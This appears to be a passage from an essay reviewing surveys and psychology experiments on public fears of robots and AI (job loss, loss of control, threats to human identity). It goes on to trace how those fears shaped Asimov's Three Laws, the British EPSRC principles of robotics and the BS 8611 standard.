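The three fears are logically separate, but the same people may have all of them. Most of the relevant recent polls are about AI, not robots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more American adults expect AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society. When Pew asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29 per cent mentioned chatbots and only 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction. Polls about AI are therefore poor evidence of what people think about robots.

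Some people do have robots in mind when they answer, though. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI was that he and others might lose their jobs. The robots he pictured were "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the motorway day and night.

### American polls about AI

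AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 for the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to both questions.

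These answers are about priorities rather than fears, and people can want protection against a risk without expecting it to happen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, measured fear more directly, finding that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. But only 38 per cent were "very" concerned, and it is easy to be "somewhat" concerned about something that could potentially happen. The poll also followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern.

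Quinnipiac's pollsters then asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent were more worried about people using AI, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents.

Fears about work are at least as common. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that job replacement was still the main fear.

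The best-known American survey of fear, run every year by researchers at Chapman University in California, gives a different order. It asks people how afraid they are of each item on a long list. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. AI "harming the political process" came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

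The two AI fears that reached the top ten in 2026 weren't on the survey's list the year before, so nobody can tell whether they have grown. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists every fear the researchers asked about in 2025, and only one item mentions AI. That item, AI replacing people in the workforce, came seventeenth, with 49.2 per cent afraid or very afraid.

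Chapman's researchers rank fears by how many people say they are afraid or very afraid, and they don't ask anyone to compare one fear with another. The rankings are therefore also easy to misread, because a more common fear isn't necessarily a stronger one. A mother afraid of what AI will do to elections may be far more afraid of losing her son. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) makes this mistake about a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) made it about an earlier survey, in which more people feared robots replacing the workforce than feared death.

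In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8 per cent of respondents were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, compared with 49.2 per cent in 2025. That small a difference could be due to chance, since the 2025 survey sampled only 1,015 people, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025). Fear of being unemployed rose much more over the same year, from 30.1 to 44.6 per cent. Since fear of AI replacing workers hardly changed, something other than AI probably caused most of that rise.

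### Polls about robots

In 2017 the researchers Liang and Lee reported that about one in four Americans feared autonomous robots and AI. Others still quote the figure, but it combines robots with AI and predates ChatGPT. It is also hard to update. Chapman University still listed robots among its technology fears in 2016, but no item on its 2025 list mentions them. Our World in Data says that comparable long-run data are rare even for AI. One exception is the polling firm YouGov's repeated question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, though people can answer yes without being worried about it.

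YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy also produced one of the few recent American surveys about robots. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Americans expect robots to start taking people's jobs within five years but don't expect to lose their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, by contrast, half feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work. The two questions differ, and a household may contain several workers, but people do seem to feel more personally threatened by AI than by robots, perhaps because far more of them have used a chatbot at work than have worked next to a robot.

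Several other surveys come from companies that sell robots. United Robotics surveyed nearly 8,000 people in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Italy. According to Euronews, nearly 80 per cent worried that robots could take people's jobs. TechIntelPro's *Hexagon study reveals global divide in attitudes toward robotics* describes a survey by Hexagon in which only 41 per cent worried about job losses. Differences in the countries and the questions probably explain most of that gap, and neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

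Hexagon's survey is more useful for comparing worries. In it, 51 per cent of people worried about hacking or misuse, 41 per cent about malfunction or physical harm, and 41 per cent about job losses. As in Quinnipiac's poll about AI, people worried more about what others might do with the machines than about the machines themselves. They were also more comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses (63 per cent) than in homes (46 per cent) or classrooms (39 per cent).

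Pollsters seem to ask much less often about the quieter kinds of mistreatment, such as humiliation or neglect. A 2012 Eurobarometer survey came close by asking about robots in care. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten report in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* that 70 per cent of respondents had a positive attitude to robots, yet more than 60 per cent thought it inappropriate to use them in the care of children, elderly people or disabled people. So at least three in ten liked robots in general but rejected them in care.

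### Is Japan free of these fears?

Attitudes vary widely between countries, but the differences don't follow a simple East-West divide. The EU's newest large survey on the subject, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), groups robots and AI together in its questions. It is based on interviews with about 26,400 people in April and May 2024 (sample size from RTÉ's *EU poll shows strong support for AI protections at work*). Across the EU, 62 per cent viewed robots and AI at work positively, with national figures ranging from 48 to 86 per cent.

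Euronews (2025) reports that 66 per cent of Europeans feared robots and AI would cause job losses, down from 72 per cent five years earlier. *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, by Verian, which carried out the survey, describes the 66 per cent as thinking that more jobs will disappear than appear. People can expect this without fearing it, as someone about to retire might. Under either wording, at least 28 per cent of Europeans must have both welcomed robots and AI at work and expected job losses.

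The survey also found that a majority supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). But 74 per cent supported a ban on fully automated decisions, and only 16 per cent thought AI should automatically fire people, though Euronews gives a figure of 33 per cent for Poland. Most Europeans seem willing to let a machine decide as long as a person can overrule it, unlike in Diallo's case, where his manager couldn't do so for three weeks.

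The best data that extend beyond Europe and address control directly are older. Innovation Origins' *Research in 11 countries* (2020) describes a survey of 11,000 adults by SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technology. More than half (55 per cent) thought robots and AI would give them less control over their own lives, while 13 per cent thought they would have more. The Dutch (61 per cent) and the South Koreans (55 per cent) were the most positive about the effects on their country, and the French (31 per cent) were the least. Dutch opinion was therefore much closer to South Korean opinion than to French.

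South Koreans were the most accepting of robots that look and behave like humans, but only 52 per cent accepted them in workplaces and public spaces, compared with 17 per cent in France. Hexagon's survey found the most enthusiasm in China, where 81 per cent were excited about robots and 75 per cent had come across them. Contact with robots might make people like them, or enthusiasts might seek them out. David Brancaccio of Marketplace raised the same question about Chapman's finding that heavy users of AI worry about it less.

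There is some direct evidence of these fears in Japan, although writers often claim that the country has none of them and point to friendly robot heroes such as Astro Boy. SIENNA's survey did not include Japan, and its results for South Korea can't be assumed to apply there. Kamide and colleagues, whose work Ferrari and colleagues summarise, showed 900 Japanese people videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations and analysed their spontaneous comments. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relationships, human identity and humanity in general.

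So Japan is not free of these fears, though they may be less common or less intense there than elsewhere. Kamide and colleagues' study can't show whether they are, because all the participants were Japanese and had just watched videos of the kinds of robots most likely to raise questions about human identity. The study is also more than a decade old.

### What people who have worked with robots fear

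In most polls, the pollster names the fear and respondents say how strongly they feel it. Markus Salo, Markus Makkonen and Henri Pirkkalainen instead asked 391 employees to describe their fears in their own words. All had worked with physical robots, such as packaging, laboratory or service robots, and 172 still did. Two-thirds lived in Britain, and most of the others lived in the United States or Canada. The researchers sorted the answers into nine main categories, and one answer could belong to more than one category.

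| Fear | Mentions | What people described |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss and role changes | 165 | Dismissal, shorter hours, mass unemployment |
| Unreliability | 94 | Breakdowns, mistakes that nobody notices |
| Safety | 61 | Injuries, hacking, loss of privacy |
| Ethics and decision-making | 45 | Poor automated decisions, inequality, managers who play down a robot's limits |
| Humanity | 44 | Less human contact, loss of team spirit |
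| Additional work and costs | 33 | Repairs, taking over the tasks of colleagues who have gone |
| Identity and self-development | 31 | Feeling worth less, losing skills |
| Robot takeover | 31 | Robots taking over the world of work, or turning against people |
| War and weapons | 5 | Robot armies |

In total, 326 people described at least one fear and 65 said they had none. Experience with robots doesn't remove every fear, although asking people "what kinds of fears" they had partly encouraged this result.

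Unprompted answers can reveal fears that a researcher would not have thought to put on a list. Unreliability came second, and it is almost the opposite of the fear that robots will become too capable. One person wrote that "even a simple floor cleaner is extremely unreliable", and another expected to end up "babysitting the robot". Open answers can also show what people mean by a familiar phrase. Some of those in the takeover category were talking about the job market, so fewer than 31 described anything like the revolt in *R.U.R.*

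Even if all 31 takeover mentions came from different people, that would be only 8 per cent of the sample, whereas 73 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned about human survival. Quinnipiac asked about AI rather than robots, and the samples were very different, but the way the researchers asked must explain some of the gap. A warehouse worker who is asked what he fears about the robots in his job will probably think of redundancy. If a pollster then asks whether AI could threaten human survival, he may say that he is somewhat concerned about that too, and mean it, even if he hadn't been thinking about it before.

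The workers also connected job loss with self-respect. One feared that robots would be "smarter, stronger, compute faster, and leave me obsolete", which is close to the shame that Anders thought he saw in T. Others worried about people besides themselves. One thought schoolchildren would suffer if robots replaced staff who could pick up on their emotional needs. This is a fear of mistreatment through neglect, even by robots that work as intended.

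The counts are only a rough guide to how common each fear is. Salo and his colleagues recruited people through an online panel and warn against generalising from the frequencies. They also asked about fears "in your current job", which makes people more likely to mention work and less likely to mention war. Someone who doesn't mention a fear may still have it.

### Do the worries come together?

Some people must hold more than one of these fears. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, and about eight in ten wanted the same for protecting workers, so at least roughly six in ten wanted both. About 64 per cent (80 per cent of 80 per cent) would want both even if the two concerns were unrelated, so this overlap doesn't show that they are connected. To find a connection, researchers need to know whether people who have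 one worry are more likely than others to have the second.

Salo and his colleagues collected 511 mentions of fears from 326 workers, or about 1.6 each, so at least some of them had more than one fear. But the published counts don't show which fears people mentioned together.

Kamide and colleagues provide better evidence on whether people hold these fears together. After analysing the comments, they ran further studies with rating scales and found a factor, a group of questions that people tend to answer in a similar way, which they called "Repulsion". It combined the fear that robots endanger humanity with the fear that they alter human identity. At least among these Japanese participants, people who saw robots as dangerous also tended to see them as a threat to what makes humans human. Experiments elsewhere have found a similar link between identity threat and realistic threat, which covers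 safety, jobs and resources.

A psychological scale of intolerance toward autonomous systems comes closer to measuring the three fears. Its items cover people becoming redundant, losing authority and losing their uniqueness. Redundancy is a form of obsolescence, and losing authority is part of losing control. Losing uniqueness has more to do with humanity's rank among other beings, and the scale doesn't cover mistreatment. A single intolerance score can help predict who will object to a new robot, but a manager can't tell from it whether they object because of pay, authority or pride.

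Scales also tend to make worries look more unified than they are. Their designers usually drop questions whose answers don't correlate with the rest, so answers to the remaining questions are bound to correlate to some extent. Even a strong correlation might reflect only a general dislike of robots. Someone who dislikes robots may agree with every negative statement about them in a questionnaire, including statements about things that had never worried that person before, and so appear to have all three fears.

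## What makes robots seem threatening, and what does the threat change?

Experiments are better than surveys at separating fear of a particular feature of robots from a general dislike of them. Psychologists randomly assign people to see either an android or a plainer robot, then ask everyone the same questions. People who dislike all robots should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the difference between the robots.

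### Realistic threat and identity threat

Most of these experiments borrow from research on conflict between human groups. People tend to distinguish an ingroup ("us") from an outgroup ("them"), which can seem threatening in two ways. *Realistic threat* is a perceived danger to people's safety, jobs or resources. *Identity threat* is a perceived danger to what makes the ingroup, in this case humanity, distinct or special.

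In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) adapted questionnaires about ethnic and national groups to measure realistic threat and identity threat from robots. People rate five statements for each threat from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. One statement about realistic threat is that robots are a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing in the long run. One about identity threat is that advances in robotics "are threatening to human uniqueness".

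Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same questionnaire in China and list all ten of its statements in *The Impact of Perceived Robot Threat on Workplace Objectification*. Five statements cover realistic threat, with three about jobs and two about safety. The other five cover identity threat and are about human uniqueness, the essence of humanity, and robots that blur the line between people and machines.

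These scales only partly match the three worries. Realistic threat combines the fear of losing work, which is one form of obsolescence, with the fear of injury, which is the crudest form of mistreatment. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to take his job but feels safe beside it could score much the same as a colleague with the opposite fears. Identity threat is closest to the shame that Anders thought he saw in T., and to the worry about humanity's rank. Neither scale covers neglect, humiliation or whether people could stop a robot. In these experiments, loss of control is mostly something researchers vary when they describe the robot.

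### An android that is better at chess

Yogeeswaran and colleagues recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from 311 of them. Each person watched a four-minute, documentary-style film about robots that clean, drive and look after elderly people. The film included a one-minute interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android that its engineer built as a copy of himself, or NAO, a small humanoid robot with the same recorded voice.

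The researchers also varied the film's claims about the robots. In one version, the robot and the narrator said that the new robots could outperform people at physical tasks such as weightlifting and tennis and mental tasks such as chess. In the other, they said only that the robots could do these tasks. Viewers then filled in the threat scales and rated their support for robotics research, including taxpayer funding for it. The table shows the average scores.

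| Robot and claim | Realistic threat (1 to 7) | Identity threat (1 to 7) | Support for research (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Humanoid, outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Both kinds of threat scores were highest for the android when people were told that robots outperform humans. People who heard no comparison rated the android and the humanoid, NAO, about equally threatening. Among people who saw NAO, the claim made no reliable difference. So neither looking human nor supposedly outperforming humans was enough by itself to raise the scores.

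The combined effect of appearance and ability was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in each of the three measures. The gap in support for research, 5.12 against 5.85, is also small compared with the differences between people who watched the same film. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had seen NAO would be the stronger supporter a little less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

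That gap is also uncertain. If appearance made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Among people who heard no comparison, the result was nearly the reverse, with the android attracting more support than the humanoid (5.94 against 5.21), though this difference was slightly less reliable. These results don't show that the public won't pay for research on androids.

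The two threats had a correlation of 0.65 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), so people who felt one tended to feel the other, as in Kamide and colleagues' Japanese studies. But the correlation is low enough for many people to feel one threat much more than the other. Realistic threat also had the stronger negative correlation with support for research (−0.45, compared with −0.30 for identity threat).

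Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that when an android outperforms people, neither looks nor ability sets humans apart. They also suggest that people may see a capable humanoid as a useful machine that is still under control, and that films such as *The Terminator* may have taught people to fear androids. They didn't test any of these explanations. Geminoid resembles a grown man and NAO resembles a toy, so the two robots differ in more than how human they look.

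### Looking human

Other experiments have found that appearance matters even when nobody mentions ability. Ferrari and colleagues showed 182 people pictures of mechanical robots, humanoids or androids, and asked how much they agreed with four statements about the damage such a robot might do. Average agreement was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The midpoint of the scale was 4, so even people who saw androids disagreed, on average, that the robots would do damage.

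The four statements were that the robot lessens the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that people could easily use it for evil, and that robots will soon control humans. The experiment shows that androids worry people more than other robots do, but it doesn't show which worry they raise, because the statements cover parts of all three worries and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

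Ferrari and colleagues explain the result by comparing androids to impostors. Groups tend to react harshly to people who falsely claim to belong to them, such as a professed vegetarian who eats meat, because impostors blur the group's boundaries. An android can't decide to deceive anyone, but it could still pass for human. In a second experiment, with 51 psychology students, androids seemed to blur the line between humans and machines the most, and this statistically explained why people expected them to do more damage.

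*I, Robot*, a follow-up with 55, 60 and 67 students in its three studies, found the same pattern. It also tested whether robots blur the distinction between humans and machines by seeming to have minds, and found little evidence that they do. Students who attributed more of a mind to a robot tended to expect more damage from it, but a human face and body better explained why the distinction seemed blurred. Most of the students were young women. Each student rated all three kinds of robot, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

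Human likeness can also have opposite effects depending on how people encounter it. Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026), in *The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI*, found that when people read about or imagined a humanlike AI system, they saw it as warmer and so were more willing to cooperate with it. When people saw pictures of robots, a more human appearance made them less willing to cooperate, to a degree that depended on how threatened they felt human uniqueness was. People may therefore welcome a humanlike manner in a machine even if they dislike a humanlike face.

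The task also matters. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more embarrassed during a medical check-up by a humanlike robot than by a machine-like one. This supports the idea that a robot can spare people embarrassment in the shower, as long as it looks like equipment.

Abilities that no human has can be unsettling too. In two online experiments reported in *Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023), with 335 and 536 people, robots that could apparently read thoughts seemed eerier than robots that could read emotions. People are used to others guessing how they feel, but they expect their thoughts to be private. People can evidently also dislike a robot for not being capable enough. In another pair of experiments, participants who saw a person harm a robot were put off by how incompetent the robot seemed, even though the person had caused its failure.

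### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, come closest to testing the fear of losing control. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while the other learned that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater identity threat. This group also had more negative attitudes to robots and was more opposed to robotics research.

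Both threats helped explain the negative attitudes and the opposition, and realistic threat was often the better explanation. This kind of analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers varied how the robots were described, not how threatened people felt. People might have agreed that a robot was dangerous because they already disliked it.

The descriptions also combined autonomy with the ability to disobey, so this experiment can't show how much of the reaction was to each. A robot can be autonomous without being able to disobey. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner plans its own route but stops when its owner presses the button.

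Researchers in Austria partly separated the two. They showed 102 people a video of a worker and a robot arm assembling a food mixer together, and asked them to imagine being the worker. In one version, the worker decided the order of the steps and the robot followed commands. In the other, the robot decided the order and told the worker what to do, and the worker could only veto its decisions. Participants rated how much the robot seemed to act on its own (its agency) and how much they felt in control.

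Among people who felt little control, those who saw more agency in the robot were more negative about working with robots and about robots' influence on society. There was no such link among other people, and no simple link overall. The importance of control fits the case of the old man's front door, where it mattered so much who could unlock it.

This is weak evidence, though. The final analysis included only 92 people, after the researchers excluded nine who didn't see the robot's autonomy as intended and one with unusual answers. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who would feel in control, so some participants may have felt powerless because they were already wary of robots.

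### Losing to a machine

In most of these experiments people only hear about a robot's abilities, but in Grundke's some are led to believe they have lost to one. In Grundke's first experiment, 104 students joined a video call with a NAO robot and answered 40 word puzzles against the clock. NAO was supposedly solving the same puzzles, and whichever of them contributed more would get priority in a raffle for 25 euros. Grundke gave the students fake scores, telling half that they had contributed 80 per cent of the solutions and the other half that NAO had.

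The students then rated statements about status, such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have". Those who had apparently lost to NAO scored 3.64 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for those who had apparently won, a large effect by the standards of this research. The effect was smaller (2.96 against 2.39) when Grundke repeated the experiment online with 589 people in Germany and an AI system without a body.

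People who felt threatened were slightly more willing to work with the machine, though Grundke had expected them to avoid it. The best predictor of willingness was how useful people thought the machine was, and a machine that wins at word puzzles is both more useful and more of a rival. An accountant might likewise worry that software that does her job faster than she can threatens her position, and use it anyway. The students who felt threatened didn't do worse at the puzzles.

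This complicates the finding that threat goes with opposition to robotics research. Grundke asked whether people would use a helpful machine, while Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked whether taxpayers should fund research on robots in general. People may well accept a robot for their own use and still wish nobody were developing robots.

Grundke didn't include a human rival, so the experiments can't show how much of the threat came from losing to a machine in particular and how much came from losing at all. Students might have felt worse if they had lost the raffle priority to a clever classmate.

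People may also respond to capable machines by changing their idea of what makes humans special. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, which describes three experiments with 920 people in total, people who saw robots as having more agency rated agency as less important to being human. This resembles the retreat that Anders warned about. The change may protect people's pride, but Danaher fears that people will lose their agency, and they might give it up more easily if they had stopped thinking it important.

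### Does the threat change how people treat each other?

Robots might also affect how people treat each other. *The influence of perceived robot threat on workplace objectification* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024; the journal version of their preprint) reports eight studies, with 3,422 participants in total, of whether people who feel threatened by robots are more inclined to treat colleagues as things. Participants rated statements such as "I would treat colleagues as a tool", which the researchers based on Martha Nussbaum's account of objectification.

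The first study surveyed 1,226 employees of three robot companies. Those who felt more threatened by robots objectified their colleagues slightly more, with correlations of 0.15 for realistic threat and 0.18 for identity threat. In the second study, 401 workers read a news article saying either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a passing fad. They then looked at photographs of six people and imagined working with them. The average objectification score was 3.54 out of 7 among those who read that robots were taking over jobs and 3.32 among those who read that robots were a fad.

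Xu and colleagues explain this through people's sense of control, their feeling of being in charge of their own lives. When that feeling weakens, people may look for a simpler and more predictable view of the world, and seeing a colleague as just a means to an end is simpler than seeing someone with hopes and moods. In several of the studies, people who felt threatened reported less control, and people with less control objectified colleagues more.

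Participants showed no such effect if they strongly believed that they or the government could control robots, or that a specific step, such as unplugging them, would work. Xu and colleagues measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so people who hold them may differ in other ways too. But if the pattern is real, being able to switch a robot off could matter even to people who never have to do it.

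The researchers conclude that identity threat causes more of this damage than realistic threat, but their evidence for that is weaker. In one experiment, people wrote about robots taking their job, about robots making them less unique as humans, or about robots as helpers. Only those who wrote about uniqueness objectified colleagues reliably more than those who wrote about helpers. But they also scored at least as high on realistic threat as those who wrote about losing their jobs, so the uniqueness essay may have been more frightening overall.

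In all of the experiments, the threatened group scored only about 0.2 to 0.35 of a point higher than the comparison group, and the averages stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Threatened people still mostly rejected treating colleagues as tools, though a little less firmly.

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, argue that robots can bring people together because a foreigner or someone of another religion may seem more like "one of us" next to a machine. They call this feeling of closeness to all humans "panhumanism" and tested it in six studies with 3,312 people.

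In one study, some people read that robots were taking over human jobs, and others read that robots were a fad. They then marked which of four groups (people of another race, people of another religion, immigrants and gay people) they would refuse to have as neighbours. Those who read about robots taking jobs rejected an average of 0.38 groups, compared with 0.59 for those who read that robots were a fad. In another study, people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and gave out bonuses averaging 100 dollars. When all the workers were human, Black workers got 4.67 dollars less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was 1.29 dollars, too small to distinguish from no gap.

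These effects are also small, and they didn't always appear. In the fifth study, people who wrote about the growing robot workforce felt closer to other human groups than people who wrote about breakfast or about a time when they felt anxious, but they were no less prejudiced overall. In another study, people rated human outgroups more favourably as doctors, bosses or partners for their children if they also had to rate a humanoid robot in those roles. Some of that effect may have come simply from comparing the humans with a robot.

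The two sets of results are hard to reconcile because Xu and colleagues used Chinese versions of the same two articles and found no difference in panhumanism between the two groups of readers. They suggest the results differ because workplaces are competitive and because filling in the threat questionnaire after reading had made their participants more aware of the threat. This is only partly convincing, since Jackson and colleagues' readers also learned that robots were taking people's jobs. The studies also drew participants from different countries and measured different outcomes, and someone could become both more tolerant of immigrants and more inclined to use their coworkers.

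A later paper more directly contradicts Jackson and colleagues, whose account implies that outgroups should benefit when people feel threatened by robots. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) began with 2017 Eurobarometer data on 27,901 people, in which those who felt more threatened by robots scored lower on an index of donations. Further studies in the paper found that the threat made people more anxious about their group's future and less inclined to help others, mainly members of outgroups.

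Jackson and colleagues also found that prejudice grew in the countries that had automated fastest. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, explains how this could fit with their experiments. When jobs disappear gradually and for no visible reason, people may blame other job-seekers, whereas seeing a robot take someone's place may encourage solidarity. If that is right, a factory that replaces a whole shift with robots in one day might cause less resentment of immigrants than one that stops hiring for ten years. But countries that automate quickly also differ from others in many ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

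Trust in society may also affect these reactions. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* reports experiments in which highly capable robots made people more favourable to strict hierarchies at work. This happened when people had read that society was disordered and lacked adequate laws, but not when they had read that it was orderly. The researchers controlled what people read, so this is better evidence than the study by Xu and colleagues, which measured people's beliefs about government.

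### What a few minutes of video can't show

Almost all of these experiments measure what people say immediately after reading an article, looking at pictures or watching a short film. In Yogeeswaran and colleagues' study, a voice told participants that Geminoid could lift a weight or win a game of chess, but they never saw it do either. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. They face no consequences for opposing robotics research on a ten-point scale, and their answers don't show how they would vote.

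The samples are limited too. People who do paid tasks on Mechanical Turk spend a lot of time online, and many of the other participants were students. Neither group represents care-home residents, who might have to live with a robot, or welders, who might lose their jobs to one.

A few weeks with a real robot could make it seem more or less threatening. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention earlier findings that people get used to an android's strange appearance after a few meetings, and that workers came to like a robot with some human features after working alongside it. A robot that often breaks down might also seem less of a threat to human uniqueness and more of a nuisance. But someone unworried by a film about robots might feel threatened when one arrives at work and a colleague leaves.

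Grundke's first experiment comes closest to a real encounter, because the students could talk with the robot and thought they were competing against it. But they met NAO only on a screen, for about fifteen minutes, and the experimenter controlled when it spoke. In more recent work, Cui and colleagues still used written descriptions, imagination and pictures, while Xu, Zhang and Yu added an in-person survey, which can't replace working beside a robot. A better test would follow people from before a robot arrives at their workplace until months afterwards, and compare them with people at similar workplaces that didn't get one.

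## How have these fears shaped robot research and design?

Robot designers know the same stories as everyone else, but that doesn't prove that fear has changed what they build. A humanoid might be small because its designers wanted to reassure people, or because small motors are cheap. The best evidence is a statement by the people involved, preferably made at the time. Several roboticists have said that fear of robots affected what they wrote about ethics, but there is much less evidence that it affected the design of the machines.

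### Asimov and the "Frankenstein complex"

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories at about the age of 20 because he was tired of reading the same plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator" (quoted in Clarke's analysis of his work). He blamed the influence of Frankenstein and of Rossum, whose name Čapek gave to his robot factory. Asimov called the fear behind this plot the "Frankenstein complex". He wanted his own robots to be machines like any others, with built-in safeguards, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters.

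The safeguards he gave them were the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in his 1942 story "Runaround":

1. A robot must not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The First Law covers injury, the simplest form of human mistreatment, and the Second Law covers loss of control. None of the laws covers human obsolescence, since robots could obey all three while taking every job. The laws also don't rule out a takeover, because the First Law outranks the Second, so a robot may disobey people to protect them. Williamson's humanoids take control for much the same reason, as do Asimov's own Machines in "The Evitable Conflict".

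Asimov was relieved that his laws of robotics contained "just enough ambiguity" to give him new plots, according to the University of Michigan, but engineers don't want ambiguity in a safety rule. Researchers have still taken his ideas seriously. According to Robotics Through Science Fiction's *The original “I, Robot” Had A Frankenstein Complex*, some humanoid researchers have developed a formal measure of how people experience the Frankenstein complex.

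### Laws for people instead of robots

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group drew up five principles and put them online the following year. Boden, Bryson and colleagues published the principles in a journal, with the group's commentary, as *Principles of robotics* (2017).

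Asimov's laws influenced the principles. Edwards (2010), a technology lawyer who took part, called her early draft "Three Laws for Roboticists". Winfield (2011), a roboticist in the group, introduced the five principles with the words "Asimov's laws updated". Bryson (2016) explained in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group intended three of the principles to correct Asimov's laws.

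| Asimov's law for robots | Principle for people | Why the group changed it, according to Bryson |
|---|---|---|
| Don't harm people or let them come to harm | Don't design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | Robots aren't responsible for anything, so the rule has to be about people using them as weapons |
| Obey people | Design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including on privacy | Even the idea of obeying implies that a robot is a moral agent |
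| Protect yourself | Design robots to be safe and secure, like other products | Robots have no selves to protect |

Under the remaining principles, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues also raise practical objections to Asimov's laws. A robot can't know every way a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what instructions mean. But their main objection is that the laws are addressed to robots, when the people who design and use robots should follow them. In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods had proposed a compromise in which people had the duty to deploy robots safely, but a robot still had to respond to people according to their roles and hand over control smoothly.

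The British principles arose partly from fear, mainly the funders' worry that the public would fear robots. According to Bryson, the research council, or someone above it, worried that the British would reject robots as they had rejected genetically modified food. Officials told the group that this would severely threaten the economy, and they were also concerned about particular people who had been promoting fear of robots in the media. In messages published with the principles, the group warned that roboticists could end up like the scientists who work on genetically modified crops, whom nobody listens to, and promised to contact journalists who got the facts wrong. The funders' concern was reasonable, since in later experiments people who learned that robots could disobey were more opposed to robotics research.

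The academics in the group had all seen people become confused about what robots are, and feared instead that companies or governments would exploit this by making a robot appear responsible for harm. Bryson gives a milder example of this confusion, in which an owner hires a house-sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. On this view, someone who expects a robot to rebel is making a similar mistake, because they also treat a product as if it had a self.

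The principles were more than public relations. The group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into their robots, even though this made the principles stricter than existing law. The council's representatives also knew that some of the researchers they funded would be angry. Most participants would have liked to rule out killing altogether, but they accepted an exception for national security because armies were already using robots.

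The principles also do little about loss of control. Naming a responsible person is useful after an accident, but it doesn't give that person more power to prevent one. The safety driver in the fatal self-driving car crash of 2018 was responsible for the car but apparently had too little control over it.

### A British standard for ethical hazards

Boden and colleagues report that the principles were incorporated into BS 8611, a British standard published in April 2016 as a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. The rule against designing robots mainly to kill or harm people, which descends from Asimov's First Law, comes first in the standard, as Digital Trends noted at the time.

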